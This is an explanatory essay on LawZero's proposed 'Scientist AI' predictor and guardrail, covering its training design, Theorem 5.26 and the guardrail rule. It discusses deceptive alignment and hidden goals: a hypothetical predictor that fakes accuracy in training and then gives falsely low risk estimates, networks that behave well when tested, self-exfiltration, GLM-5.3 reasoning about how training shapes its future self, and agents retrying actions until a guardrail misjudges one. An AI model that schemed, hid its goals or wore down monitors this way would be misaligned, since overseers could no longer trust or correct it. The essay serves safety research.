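The design assumes that, with enough data, the best explanations of what people say will mostly rely on facts about the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts usually cause beliefs, and that one fact can explain many statements at once. Suppose 40 laboratories report that a compound melts at 80°C. Explaining each report separately, at 10 bits each, would take 400 bits. Stating the melting point and a general rule that laboratories report what they measure might take 30. A prior that halves a theory's weight for every extra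 bit would then give the second explanation 2^370 times the weight of the first.

But an explanation that involves a shared mistake can be just as short. "All 40 laboratories copied an old textbook" also explains every report, and it could be true even if the compound doesn't melt at 80°C. Deciding between the two explanations requires evidence that distinguishes them, such as a measurement by someone who never saw the textbook. In fields with no such evidence, the answer depends largely on the prior.

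An experiment with small networks gives some reason to worry about consistent mistakes. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained networks from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then divided the probability a network gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and all the wrong solutions that could have been generated for the problem in that version. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

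With random errors, the largest network in the main experiment (86 million parameters) scored 59%. The smaller ones scored below 50%, partly because they spread probability over wrong answers that never appeared in the data. With a consistent false rule, no network preferred the correct solution, and scores ranged from 44% to 49%. The largest network did prefer the correct solution, scoring 56%, over a different kind of false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov had expected the length of a rule's description to explain such differences, but two experiments designed to show this did not.

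These results do not test contextualization. The training data included no sources or measurements, and the networks did not have to estimate whether a solution was true. A false arithmetic rule also conflicts with little else in a closed set of exercises, whereas the claim that the Earth is flat conflicts with flight times and eclipses. But the experiment does show that training on contradictory text doesn't reliably favour the truth when the falsehood is consistent, so the extra parts of LawZero's design would have to make the truth win out.

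### Does the factual form keep its meaning?

Some claims can never be checked directly. Suppose a newspaper accuses a minister of deliberately misleading parliament. No instrument records intentions, so the data contain only communication acts: accusations, denials and perhaps the findings of an inquiry. The Explainer still has to use the statement "the minister meant to mislead parliament" to explain each accusation, so the predictor is still trained on statements in the factual form. But the procedure doesn't directly fix what the sentence represents in the network. It could come to represent "most well-informed people would say that the minister meant to mislead parliament".

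Bengio and colleagues reply that the sentence has to fit much other evidence. It must be consistent with its paraphrases, translations and implications, and it must contradict its denial. A private meaning that matched some records by coincidence would usually fail to match other evidence, and describing it would take extra bits. Where the meaning remains unclear, the predictor is supposed to report a probability that reflects the uncertainty.

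This argument is good against arbitrary meanings but weaker against the "well-informed people" reading, because well-informed people also tend to stay consistent when they paraphrase or translate. In 2025, Bengio said that drift in the meaning of the latent variables might prove the hardest part of the programme. He suggested checking whether the variables mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. This check should catch a bizarre meaning, but it could miss a drift towards what people would say, since ordinary models learn from what people say.

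### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network may also contain information that its answers do not reveal. In a 2021 report, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center called the task of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". The difficulty of this task is the main objection to any safety argument that relies on an AI's honesty.

Suppose a network trains on bank records that auditors have labelled "sound" or "unsound", and the auditors always miss one kind of fraud. The network may learn to detect this fraud internally, because doing so helps it predict later transactions. When asked whether a bank's accounts are sound, it could answer from that information or predict what the auditors would say. Training favours predicting the auditors, even though this hides the fraud, because it matches every label, while the truthful answer counts as an error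 whenever the auditors missed the fraud.

Contextualization removes this incentive. The auditors' verdict becomes a record that they called the accounts sound, and "the accounts are sound" becomes a latent variable that has to fit the later transactions too. But the labels also tied the word "sound" to a meaning. Without them, the design relies on the factual form keeping its meaning in a field where nobody observes the truth directly.

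The Explainer is meant to make the system's reasoning explicit. When the system uses the Explainer, it calculates the final probability from the stated intermediate claims. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support the conclusion should therefore make the predictor's probabilities inconsistent and raise its loss. Bengio and colleagues say this covers knowledge that the network can put into words, but they do not claim to have solved the problem for internal information that it can't. They argue that such information would be dangerous only if it produced many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare.

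In his talk, Bengio set a more modest target than full disclosure. He treated the predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown", and argued that with enough data and computing power it would not be confidently wrong, though it might answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out. This is acceptable for a guardrail, which can block an action whenever the predictor is unsure that the action is safe.

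Most questions about harm have no certain answer yet, so Bengio rephrased them as claims about probability. For example, "this action will cause harm" becomes "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%", which is either true or false given the prior and the data. With enough computation, a predictor could in principle work out which.

To prove that confident errors become rare, Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, gaps of any fixed size between the predictor's probabilities and the posterior's become rare among the questions people actually ask. If the predictor gives a statement more than 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%, the gap is more than five percentage points, so errors of this kind must become rare too. Someone worried about latent knowledge would dispute the assumption, because it amounts to assuming that the predictor's answers approach the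 honest ones. Even if such errors are rare overall, one could still occur on a very important question.

Present-day language models sometimes state falsehoods while representing the correct answer internally. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) tested seven models on MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. Without retraining the models, they adjusted their internal activity as they ran, spreading the adjustment across the network's layers in a bell-shaped pattern. This made six of the seven more honest than either no adjustment or an adjustment to a single layer. None of these models was trained on contextualized data, so the result doesn't show whether LawZero's predictor would have the same gap between knowledge and answers.

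### What have experiments shown so far?

As of late 2026, neither LawZero nor anyone else seems to have published a test of contextualization. LawZero's list of its research included none in late November, but the list left out the July paper, so it may be missing other work too. One experiment on the list showed that language models can detect artificial disturbances to their internal activity, but it didn't test contextualization.

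There is some evidence that training a model to act makes it worse at predicting. Bengio and colleagues cite *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), in which Margaret Li and others compared language models before and after training on human feedback. After this training, the models were better assistants but worse at predicting the next word of arbitrary documents. Li and her co-authors suggested that these models plan their answers around stock phrases, which helps them write coherently but makes them assign too little probability to texts without those phrases. The later experiments on o3 and Olmo 3 measured reward-seeking, not predictive accuracy. These studies all examined what reinforcement learning adds to a text predictor, and none included a model trained on contextualized data, so they cannot show whether such a model would avoid imitating the goals of the people who wrote its training text.

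Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of their assumptions. Researchers could ask about the same claim in both forms, as a fact and as something a person said, and check that the answers differ when they should. They could reword or translate a question and check whether the probability stays the same, or test the factual form on subjects where the training data contained almost only communication acts. They could also read samples from the Explainer to see whether it relies on facts about the world.

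The finished predictor is not supposed to start from an existing language model. But Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning one on contextualized data would be a useful early experiment, since researchers could compare the fine-tuned model's safety and reasoning with the original's. Larger tests may follow, as LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the Scientist AI at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

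## Could a dangerous predictor still arise by accident?

Consequence invariance restricts the signals used to train a network, but it doesn't determine which calculations the network learns to perform. Many different calculations can give the same accurate predictions, and some might include a goal for the world. A network with such a goal could predict accurately only because accuracy serves that goal for now.

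Evan Hubinger and others described this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training is a search through possible networks for one with a low loss. The network it finds may itself run a search, for example by comparing plans and choosing the best one, and the aim of that search may differ from the aim of training. They compared this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. A network with its own goal might also behave well during training and testing but change its behaviour later, which they called deceptive alignment.

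Suppose a predictor has somehow acquired the goal of getting more computers installed. It has also learned enough about training to expect that wrong answers would change its parameters, so it answers every training question accurately. After release, someone asks about the risks of a plan that includes several new data centres, and it gives a falsely low estimate. Its training loss looked like an honest predictor's, and its developers followed the LawZero rule throughout.

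### The reply in three steps

Bengio and colleagues leave open whether such goals can form. Whatever happens inside a predictor, it can do serious harm only through its answers, and they argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that gives the answers such harm would require.

The argument covers only harms that require the predictor to make either many errors in the same direction or a few extremely large ones. One example is a system that gradually concentrates money or political power in one actor's hands. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise this risk, so for this to happen, the predictor would have to underestimate the risk repeatedly. Its false estimates would also have to be consistent with one another and with whatever innocent explanation people have for what is happening.

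Predictors whose errors would let one particular harmful plan through should be rare, even among equally inaccurate predictors. Predictors with the same loss can make their errors in different places, and in most cases the errors would fall on unrelated questions, with some predictions too high and others too low.

Training would therefore need something to guide it to these few dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues compare a harmful outcome that is hard to bring about to a needle in a haystack, which a search can find reliably only if some signal shows when it is getting closer. Under consequence invariance, no training signal depends on how close a predictor is to causing the harm. Training still favours some predictors over others with the same loss because they are easier to reach, but any overlap between them and the dangerous ones would be accidental.

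The first step excludes some serious harms. If a single wrong approval let an AI system copy itself to an outside server, the harm would need no coordination. Bengio and colleagues include such copying among the events they mean to cover. Including it is reasonable if the copy would need many further approvals to keep running unnoticed, but less so if one approval is enough.

### Theorem 5.26

The formal version defines a predictor as dangerous if using it, with the guardrail switched on, raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose the chance of the harm is 0.1% if the system never answers, and the designers set the limit at 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a predictor is dangerous if using it raises the chance above about 0.27%.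 These probabilities come from the posterior, so the definition doesn't count hazards for which the data contain no evidence.

Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss and define two quantities:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks with random starting parameters.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band, at any step.

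Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $\nu_t$ stand for probabilities after $t$ updates, so that $\nu_0$ describes the random starting networks, and let $B$ be a band. Every predictor is in exactly one band, so

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_B \nu_t(\text{dangerous} \mid B)\,\nu_t(B).$$

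By the definition of $C_{\text{bad}}$, the dangerous share of each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times what it was at the start. By the definition of $R_{\text{shell}}$, the starting share was at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. Therefore

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B \nu_t(B) = C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}},$$

because the probabilities of the bands add up to one.

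For example, suppose there are three bands, in which 1, 2 and 4 out of every million random networks are dangerous, and training can multiply these shares by at most 10. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is 4 in a million, so the theorem gives a limit of 40 in a million. If 90% of training runs end in the first band and 10% in the second, the true probability is at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20, or 11 in a million.

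As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem is simple algebra once its conditions are granted. It requires $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be finite but not small. If one random network in a trillion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by a trillion, the theorem would only limit the probability to at most 100%. LawZero announced that under clearly stated conditions the chance of a dangerous system is "extremely small". This is correct only if the conditions include that the initial share times the multiplier is extremely small. The paper gives reasons to expect this but does not prove it.

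Defining danger with a stricter limit on added risk makes more predictors count as dangerous, but this can increase $R_{\text{shell}}$ and weaken the theorem's guarantee.

### How rare could dangerous predictors be?

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe psychological damage to many users who were healthy at first. They assume that the chatbot would need 100 critical replies to harm each of 100 users, so the predictor would have to approve 10,000 replies that it should have blocked. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

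$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

This calculation is meant only to illustrate scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. The result also depends on how many errors the harm requires. If it required only one wrong approval, the same calculation would give 1%.

An appendix to the paper replaces independence with a geometric picture, in which the difference between a predictor and the posterior is an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. In the simplest case, all the arrows in a band have the same length and are equally likely to point in any direction. Harm depends on only a few dimensions, and a predictor can be dangerous only if those dimensions account for an unusually large share of its total squared error.

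Suppose there are a million dimensions and 100 of them are related to the harm. On average, those 100 account for 0.01% of the squared error. Suppose also that a dangerous predictor needs at least 1%, a hundred times the average. With $d$ dimensions, an average share $a$ and a required share $v$, the fraction of predictors that reach $v$ is at most

$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v\ln\frac{v}{a} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-a}\right)\right].$$

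The expression in round brackets is about 0.0362. Multiplying it by 500,000 gives about 18,100, so the limit is about $e^{-18{,}100}$, which has more than 7,800 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

This number depends heavily on the required share, which nobody has derived for a real harm. If a dangerous predictor needed only twice the average share, the limit would be about $e^{-19}$, or four in a billion. The required share should also vary between bands. A very inaccurate predictor has large errors everywhere, so even an average share might mislead the guardrail.

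### One cause can produce many errors

The tiny probabilities come from treating errors as independent. But a network uses the same parameters to answer every question, so one flaw can affect thousands of answers.

In the chatbot example, suppose one predictor in 10,000 has learned the false general rule that slow changes in a person's mood are harmless. These predictors approve all 10,000 bad replies. The others make each error independently, 1% of the time. The share that make every error is now

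$$0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.01^{10{,}000} \approx 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000 instead of one in $10^{20{,}000}$. The rate of each individual error has hardly changed, rising from 1% to 1.01%. Engineers who measured errors one question at a time would therefore not notice the difference. This is a thought experiment, and how often real predictors would learn such a rule is unknown.

An untrained network could have an even simpler flaw, which is to give everything a probability of 50%. It would then estimate the same risk whether or not the system releases an answer, so the estimated increase in risk would always be zero and the guardrail would approve every reply. If the chatbot is harmful, the network would make all 10,000 errors without any goal or coordination. Bengio and colleagues argue that starting with answers near 50% should make false reassurance less likely, since 50% is far above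 any sensible threshold for harm. That holds for a guardrail based on the risk itself, but theirs is based only on the increase.

Developers would notice such a network's high loss and not release it. But $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest dangerous share in any band, so a single band of networks that predict poorly could make the theorem's limit useless. The appendix avoids this by calculating a separate limit for each band and weighting it by the probability that training has reached that band.

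In response to the general objection, Bengio and colleagues argue that training still penalizes errors that share a cause. A predictor that calls a harmful plan safe must also misjudge reworded versions of the question, the intermediate steps and their implications. Otherwise, its answers will contradict one another and raise its loss. They add that an inner goal would either appear in the Explainer's proposed explanations or require a long series of coordinated errors, which are already accounted for in the theorem.

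This reply works well against errors that conflict with the rest of what the network has learned. It is weaker against a general, self-consistent mistake, such as the false rule about moods. Krestnikov's small networks were no more likely to learn correct arithmetic than a consistent false rule. A false rule about psychology, where there are few measurements, might also not conflict with much of the data.

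A predictor with such a rule wouldn't be lying in the ordinary sense, because it would have no other belief to conceal. Under an earlier definition, an AI is honest if it believes what it states. Owain Evans and others proposed this definition and warned that training for honesty could then encourage "strategic delusion", in which a system comes to believe convenient falsehoods. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a paper that discusses LawZero's approach, attributes this problem to the definition being too simple. LawZero's definition avoids it by comparing answers with the posterior instead of the network's beliefs, so a sincerely deluded predictor counts as dishonest. But developers can't calculate the posterior exactly, so they couldn't reliably detect the delusion this way.

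### Errors that barely affect the loss

The geometric calculation assumes that errors are equally likely in every direction. Bengio and colleagues warn that its result can fail if the errors that matter for harm lie along "flat" directions of the loss, where a predictor can change a lot with almost no change in its loss.

In the example with a million dimensions, suppose the training loss gives errors on the 100 harm-related questions a hundredth of the normal weight. These errors can then be ten times as large, and their squares a hundred times as large, with the same effect on the loss. The average share of squared error on the harm-related questions rises from 0.01% to about 1%, the level a dangerous predictor needed. About 45% of the predictors in the band now reach that level, instead of one in $e^{18{,}100}$.

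The design therefore requires trainers to give substantial weight to questions about harm. This should help if the trainers know which questions those are. They can easily include a general category such as "questions about cyberattacks", but the few questions that a new kind of attack depends on may be a tiny part of that category. Flat directions can also come from the network's structure, which the choice of questions doesn't control.

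A predictor can have an excellent average loss while making serious errors on a few rare questions. LawZero says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because dangerous errors are also inaccuracies and training penalizes them. The penalty is real, but its size depends on how much weight the loss gives to the questions where those errors occur.

### What else does training favour?

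Even if dangerous predictors are rare among random networks, training might make them common. The appendix limits the dangerous share of a band $B$ after $t$ updates by

$$\exp\left[K_B(t) + K_B^{\mu} + \ln N_H(B) - d_B\Psi_B\right].$$

The last term, $d_B\Psi_B$, was 18,100 in the example and measures how rare one dangerous pattern is in the idealized geometry. The term $N_H(B)$ is the number of different patterns of error that could produce the harm. $K_B^{\mu}$ allows for the possibility that real starting networks are more prone to these patterns than the geometry implies, and $K_B(t)$ allows for the possibility that training makes them even more common.

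Having many possible patterns doesn't by itself undo the result. If any 100 of the million questions could serve, there would be about $10^{442}$ patterns. That adds 1,018 to the exponent, raising the limit to about $e^{-17{,}082}$. The starting networks and training together would have to make dangerous predictors more common by a factor of about $e^{17{,}082}$ to overcome that limit.

Networks may routinely produce such factors, even though they sound impossible. Suppose a network makes an error on each of 100,000 similar questions, and each error can be either too high or too low. If the directions were independent, the errors would all point the same way in about one case in $10^{30{,}000}$. But if the network is slightly too optimistic about that kind of question, they will all point the same way. Networks generalize, so their errors tend to follow patterns that are extremely rare among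 all possible arrangements. The argument holds only if training doesn't favour the dangerous patterns in particular, and their rarity among all arrangements doesn't establish this.

Bengio and colleagues expect $K_B(t)$ to grow with the number of coordinated errors the harm requires, 100 in this example, and not with the million questions. They reason that training depends only on things like the size of the errors and the slope of the loss, none of which labels a predictor as dangerous. Consequence invariance supports this reasoning by ruling out any direct preference for the harm over equally probable alternatives. They don't claim that it makes $K_B(t)$ zero, since ordinary features such as capability could still happen to correlate with danger.

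Training for accuracy could accidentally favour predictors with inner goals. Most of what a predictor has to predict about people involves planning, so an ability to plan probably helps it. If networks with a general planner improve faster in training than networks that learn separate rules for each situation, training would favour planners for reasons unrelated to harm. If planners are also more likely to acquire goals of their own, the share of dangerous predictors would rise too. No one has shown that this happens in networks trained on accuracy alone, but the link between planning and goals need not be a coincidence.

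### Can anyone measure the two quantities?

Neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$ has been measured, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They propose looking for evidence against small values instead. Researchers could train many networks from different random starts, sort them by loss, and search hard for dangerous ones within each narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare.

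Finding no dangerous networks would be much less informative than finding one. If researchers tested 1,000 networks and none was dangerous, they could be 95% confident that the dangerous share was below about 0.3%. This is useful evidence, but 0.3% is far above $10^{-20{,}000}$. Even that conclusion would be weaker if some dangerous networks recognized the test and behaved well during it.

Another problem is that researchers can't estimate the dangerous share of a low-loss band by generating random networks and waiting for accurate ones. $R_{\text{shell}}$ describes random networks, which almost never predict as well as trained ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are without waiting for them to occur by chance.

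They also propose a test for $K_B(t)$, in which researchers would choose a harmless behaviour as a stand-in for danger and compare networks with nearly equal losses. If the gradients or other quantities available to the training program predicted which networks had the behaviour, training could favour it by accident. The test looks feasible with small networks and would directly check the part of the argument that depends on consequence invariance.

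### Could the honest answer itself be hostile?

Theorem 5.26 is about predictors that differ from the posterior. According to the "malign prior" argument, the posterior itself may be dangerous, in which case more accurate training would make things worse.

The argument applies to priors that favour short theories, like the one LawZero has in mind. A short program can describe the laws of a universe, and some of these universes would contain intelligent beings. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere makes decisions using a prior over short programs. They could then produce data identical to ours up to some date, followed by whatever would influence those decisions. The program "run this universe and read the data its inhabitants have prepared" would fit our records perfectly.

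Whether the hostile theory would outweigh the true one depends on their lengths. Suppose the true theory of our data takes 1,200 bits to write down and the hostile one takes 1,150. Both fit the data equally well, so a prior that halves a theory's weight for every extra bit gives the hostile theory $2^{50}$ (about a quadrillion) times the weight of the true one. These lengths are invented, and nobody knows how to compare the real ones.

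Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior can contain a theory about a malicious agent without itself being a malicious agent. If such a theory came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain the data. The theory should also make the system more cautious, because an agent with harmful plans makes harm more likely. Suppose this theory has a weight of 10% and gives a plan a 40% chance of causing a disaster, while an ordinary theory has the other 90% and gives the plan a 0.1% chance. The posterior risk is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 4.1%, which is enough to trigger most guardrails.

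That calculation assumes that the hostile theory predicts the harm. In the malign prior argument, the beings choose what their theory predicts. If they make it give the plan a 0% chance of disaster, the posterior risk falls to 0.09%, slightly lower than without them. The reply is therefore good against a theory that describes a villain inside our world, but less convincing when the villain chooses the theory's predictions.

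Contextualization may help here, because the theories have to explain measurements and statements through causes that people can put into words. A hidden universe would be a strange cause of a thermometer reading. A real network also can't simulate whole universes to answer a question. But the paper assumes a neutral prior and does not prove that any particular prior is neutral. It explicitly excludes priors or datasets that somebody has engineered to steer the posterior towards harm.

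### What if training never gets close enough?

Readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small can rely on a weaker result in the paper, which uses neither $C_{\text{bad}}$ nor $R_{\text{shell}}$. As computing power grows, a predictor's answers approach the posterior, so the whole system's behaviour approaches that of a system using the exact posterior. If that ideal system is safe, the real one becomes safe in the limit.

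The ideal system must be safe over its whole period of use, and a limit on each answer doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the guardrail allows each answer to raise the log-odds of a harm by up to 0.01. If the system gives 1,000 answers that each reach this limit and the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume that the total stays within the limit. One of their suggestions is a fixed risk budget for all the answers combined.

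The result in the limit also doesn't show how safe a predictor is after any finite amount of training, which is all that a real predictor will get. A network might match the posterior on all but one question in a million and still be dangerous because of that one. Theorem 5.26 is meant to cover finite training.

In online discussions of the 2025 version of the design, one critic doubted that developers could tell whether training had approached the right answer or stopped at a network that was almost as accurate but worked quite differently. Other critics questioned whether Bayesian methods prevent rare failures, since any practical version considers only a few of the theories that fit the data, and all of these could fail to predict the same danger.

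The July paper replies that limited computing power causes errors and uncertainty but does not create a reward for steering the world. Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when the predictor's uncertainty is high. These measures deal with ordinary approximation errors if the predictor's uncertainty is a reliable guide to when it will be wrong. The reply doesn't settle the worry about inner goals, because Hubinger and his co-authors were concerned with goals that can form even if training doesn't reward them.

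Another criticism was that a predictor might send messages to itself by affecting the world in ways that show up in the data for a later training run. Training on a fixed dataset wouldn't teach it to do this, but a predictor that already had a long-term goal could still try.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, notes that critics doubt the approach would be as reliable in practice as in theory. Bengio told him that the mathematical conditions were sufficient for a vanishingly small risk but perhaps not necessary. If they are not necessary, a predictor that fails to meet them could still be safe, but without the guarantee. LawZero describes the result in its announcement as a formal case that rests on assumptions, but states without qualification in *The Case for Scientist AI* that this training "does not produce a schemer".

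### A model that thinks about its own training

Deceptive alignment requires a network to know something about its training and to act on that knowledge. Recent evidence shows that some language models already do this. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports a finding from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In transcripts of standard tests, GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later versions of itself.

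For instance, the model considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely. It sometimes took this into account when deciding how to act in what it believed was training. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to provoke such reasoning. Højmark and Newman think the model was protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals.

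The finding applies only indirectly to LawZero's predictor. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning came from reinforcement learning, during which the model learned to think about how it would be graded and rewarded. LawZero doesn't plan to use reinforcement learning for the predictor. Another difference is that GLM-5.3 chooses actions, whereas the predictor only gives probabilities.

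Under reinforcement learning, a scheming model can influence which of its habits become stronger by choosing what to do. A predictor that trains on fixed records can't, because its answers don't change the targets. But it could still protect a goal it already had. If its answers were accurate enough, the updates would be close to zero and would leave the goal intact.

The predictor would probably have the knowledge to do this, because its data would include descriptions of how developers train AI systems. GLM-5.3 is an example of a model that applies such knowledge to itself without prompting. Researchers could check whether small predictors trained under the LawZero rule do the same by comparing their answers to questions that seem to come from training with their answers to questions that seem to come from users. Højmark and Newman recommend studying models throughout training, not only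 at the end, because a model that had learned to hide its goals might show no sign of them by then.

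## Can such a predictor do useful work safely?

Suppose developers manage to train a predictor with no hidden goals. All it does is take a question and return a probability, but Bengio and colleagues expect it to be useful for forecasting, scientific work and checking the actions other AI systems are about to take.

### Forecasts, experiments and checks

Forecasting needs the least extra machinery. A water authority could ask how likely a drought is next summer and get a probability, along with the intermediate statements behind it. Bengio said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that the system would also give a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the probability is. For a 50% forecast on a coin toss, the interval might run from 49% to 51%. For a 50% forecast on a subject the predictor had hardly trained on, it might run from 10% to 90%, and the scaffold could then decline to answer.

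Scientists could ask the predictor how probable each of several rival theories is, given the measurements so far, and use it to choose their next experiment. Suppose a crop disease spreads either by insects or through the soil, and the predictor gives each theory a probability of 50%. Plants under fine netting would have a 90% chance of staying healthy if insects spread the disease and a 10% chance if it spreads through the soil. For plants in a drier field, the chances would be 40% and 60%.

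A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%. Whatever happens under the netting, one theory will end up at 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The experiment therefore provides 0.53 bits of information. The drier field would leave the better theory at only 60% and provide 0.03 bits, so the netting is about 18 times as informative. The predictor supplies the probabilities and ordinary code does the arithmetic. Bengio suggested that the same system could also rule out experiments likely to hurt people.

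LawZero plans to start by using the predictor to check other AI systems. According to Be Giant, the predictor would estimate the chance that an action proposed by a system such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini will cause harm, and a guardrail would block the action if the risk was too high. Bengio wants to start here because he thinks blocking a bad action takes only a prediction of harm, so the checker doesn't need to be an agent.

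### The guardrail rule

The rule compares two estimates from the predictor. One is the probability of a named harm $H$ if the system releases its answer $q$, and the other is the probability of $H$ if it gives no answer. With $c$ for the context, the guardrail calculates

$$\Delta = \max\bigl(0,\; \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \operatorname{do}(\text{release } q)) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \operatorname{do}(\text{no answer}))\bigr),$$

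where $\operatorname{logit}$ turns a probability into log-odds. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system outputs a symbol meaning "no prediction".

Suppose the chance of a disease outbreak is 0.1% if the system gives no answer and 0.3% if it explains how to grow a certain virus. The log-odds rise by about 1.1, from −6.91 to −5.81, so a threshold of 1 blocks the answer. The table applies the same threshold to other cases.

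| Chance of harm with no answer | Chance of harm with the answer | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 1.10 | Withhold |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Release |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.10 | Withhold |
| 10% | 20% | 0.81 | Release |

The rule limits the factor by which an answer can multiply the odds of harm, but not how much it can add to the probability. With a threshold of 1, it can block an answer that adds two chances in a million and release one that adds ten in a hundred. For a harm that is already fairly likely, designers would need a much lower threshold or a separate limit on the absolute increase. Bengio thinks society should choose the threshold, based on how much risk of each kind of harm it will accept.

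The designers also have to name the harm, which they can do in ordinary language. The predictor is supposed to consider every reasonable reading of what they write. Suppose they write "serious harm to the public", and this has two reasonable readings. Under the first, which has a probability of 70%, an answer would leave the risk at 0.1%. Under the second, which has a probability of 30%, the answer would raise the risk to 2%. The average risk is then 0.67%, a rise of 1.9 in log-odds from 0.1%, so the guardrail withholds the answer even though it adds no risk under the more likely reading.

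This protection doesn't cover harms that nobody named. Bengio and colleagues concede that choosing the right harm is very difficult, and that a definition that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem. They argue that their own definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail. A bad definition would let some harmful answers through, but it wouldn't give the predictor a bad goal.

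They also assume that giving no answer is the cautious choice, which may be false when the guardrail controls actions. Suppose a self-driving car is skidding, and the chance of a crash is 50% if the computer does nothing, 10% if it brakes and 45% if it accelerates. The rule compares each action only with doing nothing, so it allows both, even though braking is much safer than accelerating. In such cases, the designers need a safer default to compare with, such as a tested emergency stop.

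### Small risks add up

An answer that raises the log-odds by 0.05, far below a threshold of 1, increases a risk of 0.1% to only 0.105%. If the system gives 100 such answers and their effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5. This multiplies the odds by about 148 and brings the risk to about 13%, even though the guardrail correctly approved every answer.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how the effects of separate answers combine, and they may not simply add. If 100 people ask for the same widely known fact, the later answers may add almost nothing. But two answers can be harmless separately and dangerous together. Suppose each half of a recipe for a poison raises the log-odds by 0.02 alone, but the two halves together raise them by 2. If the guardrail's context includes earlier answers, it estimates a rise of 1.98 when someone asks for the second half, and withholds that half. If the two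 requests come from different accounts and the context covers only one account, the guardrail approves both.

The proposed risk budget becomes hard to enforce as the number of answers grows. With a budget of 1 and 100 answers, each answer could raise the log-odds by 0.01. With a million answers, each could raise them by only 0.000001, so the predictor would have to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.1000001%. A realistic predictor is unlikely to be that accurate.

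A running budget would be more practical. The system would subtract each answer's estimated rise in risk from the budget, so most questions about grammar or cooking would use none of it. Once the budget ran out, the system would have to refuse every answer that added any risk. Answers that reduced risk couldn't restore the budget, because the formula for $\Delta$ counts a reduction as zero. Bengio and colleagues mention resetting the budget after each episode of use, but this would let the risk build up again over many episodes.

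### Checking an AI that keeps trying

A guardrail on another AI system can also fail because that system may try many actions until one gets through. Suppose an action would raise the log-odds of harm by 2, and the guardrail's estimates of this increase have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail mistakenly approves the action about 2.3% of the time. If an agent proposes 100 versions of the action and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 90%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces this chance to about 13% but also blocks more harmless actions.

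This can happen even if the agent intends no harm and just keeps looking for a way to finish its task. If it trains by reinforcement learning against the guardrail's past decisions, it may learn which kinds of action the guardrail misjudges. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest would be "hopeless", because no neural network is free of errors.

Companies already use monitors, but Bengio sees a problem with both common kinds. The agent being watched may easily fool a small classifier. A full-sized language model is harder to fool, but it is itself an agent and may have hidden goals. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, understood that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. Wiblin thought a checker built in a very different way would at least be independent, even if it were less intelligent.

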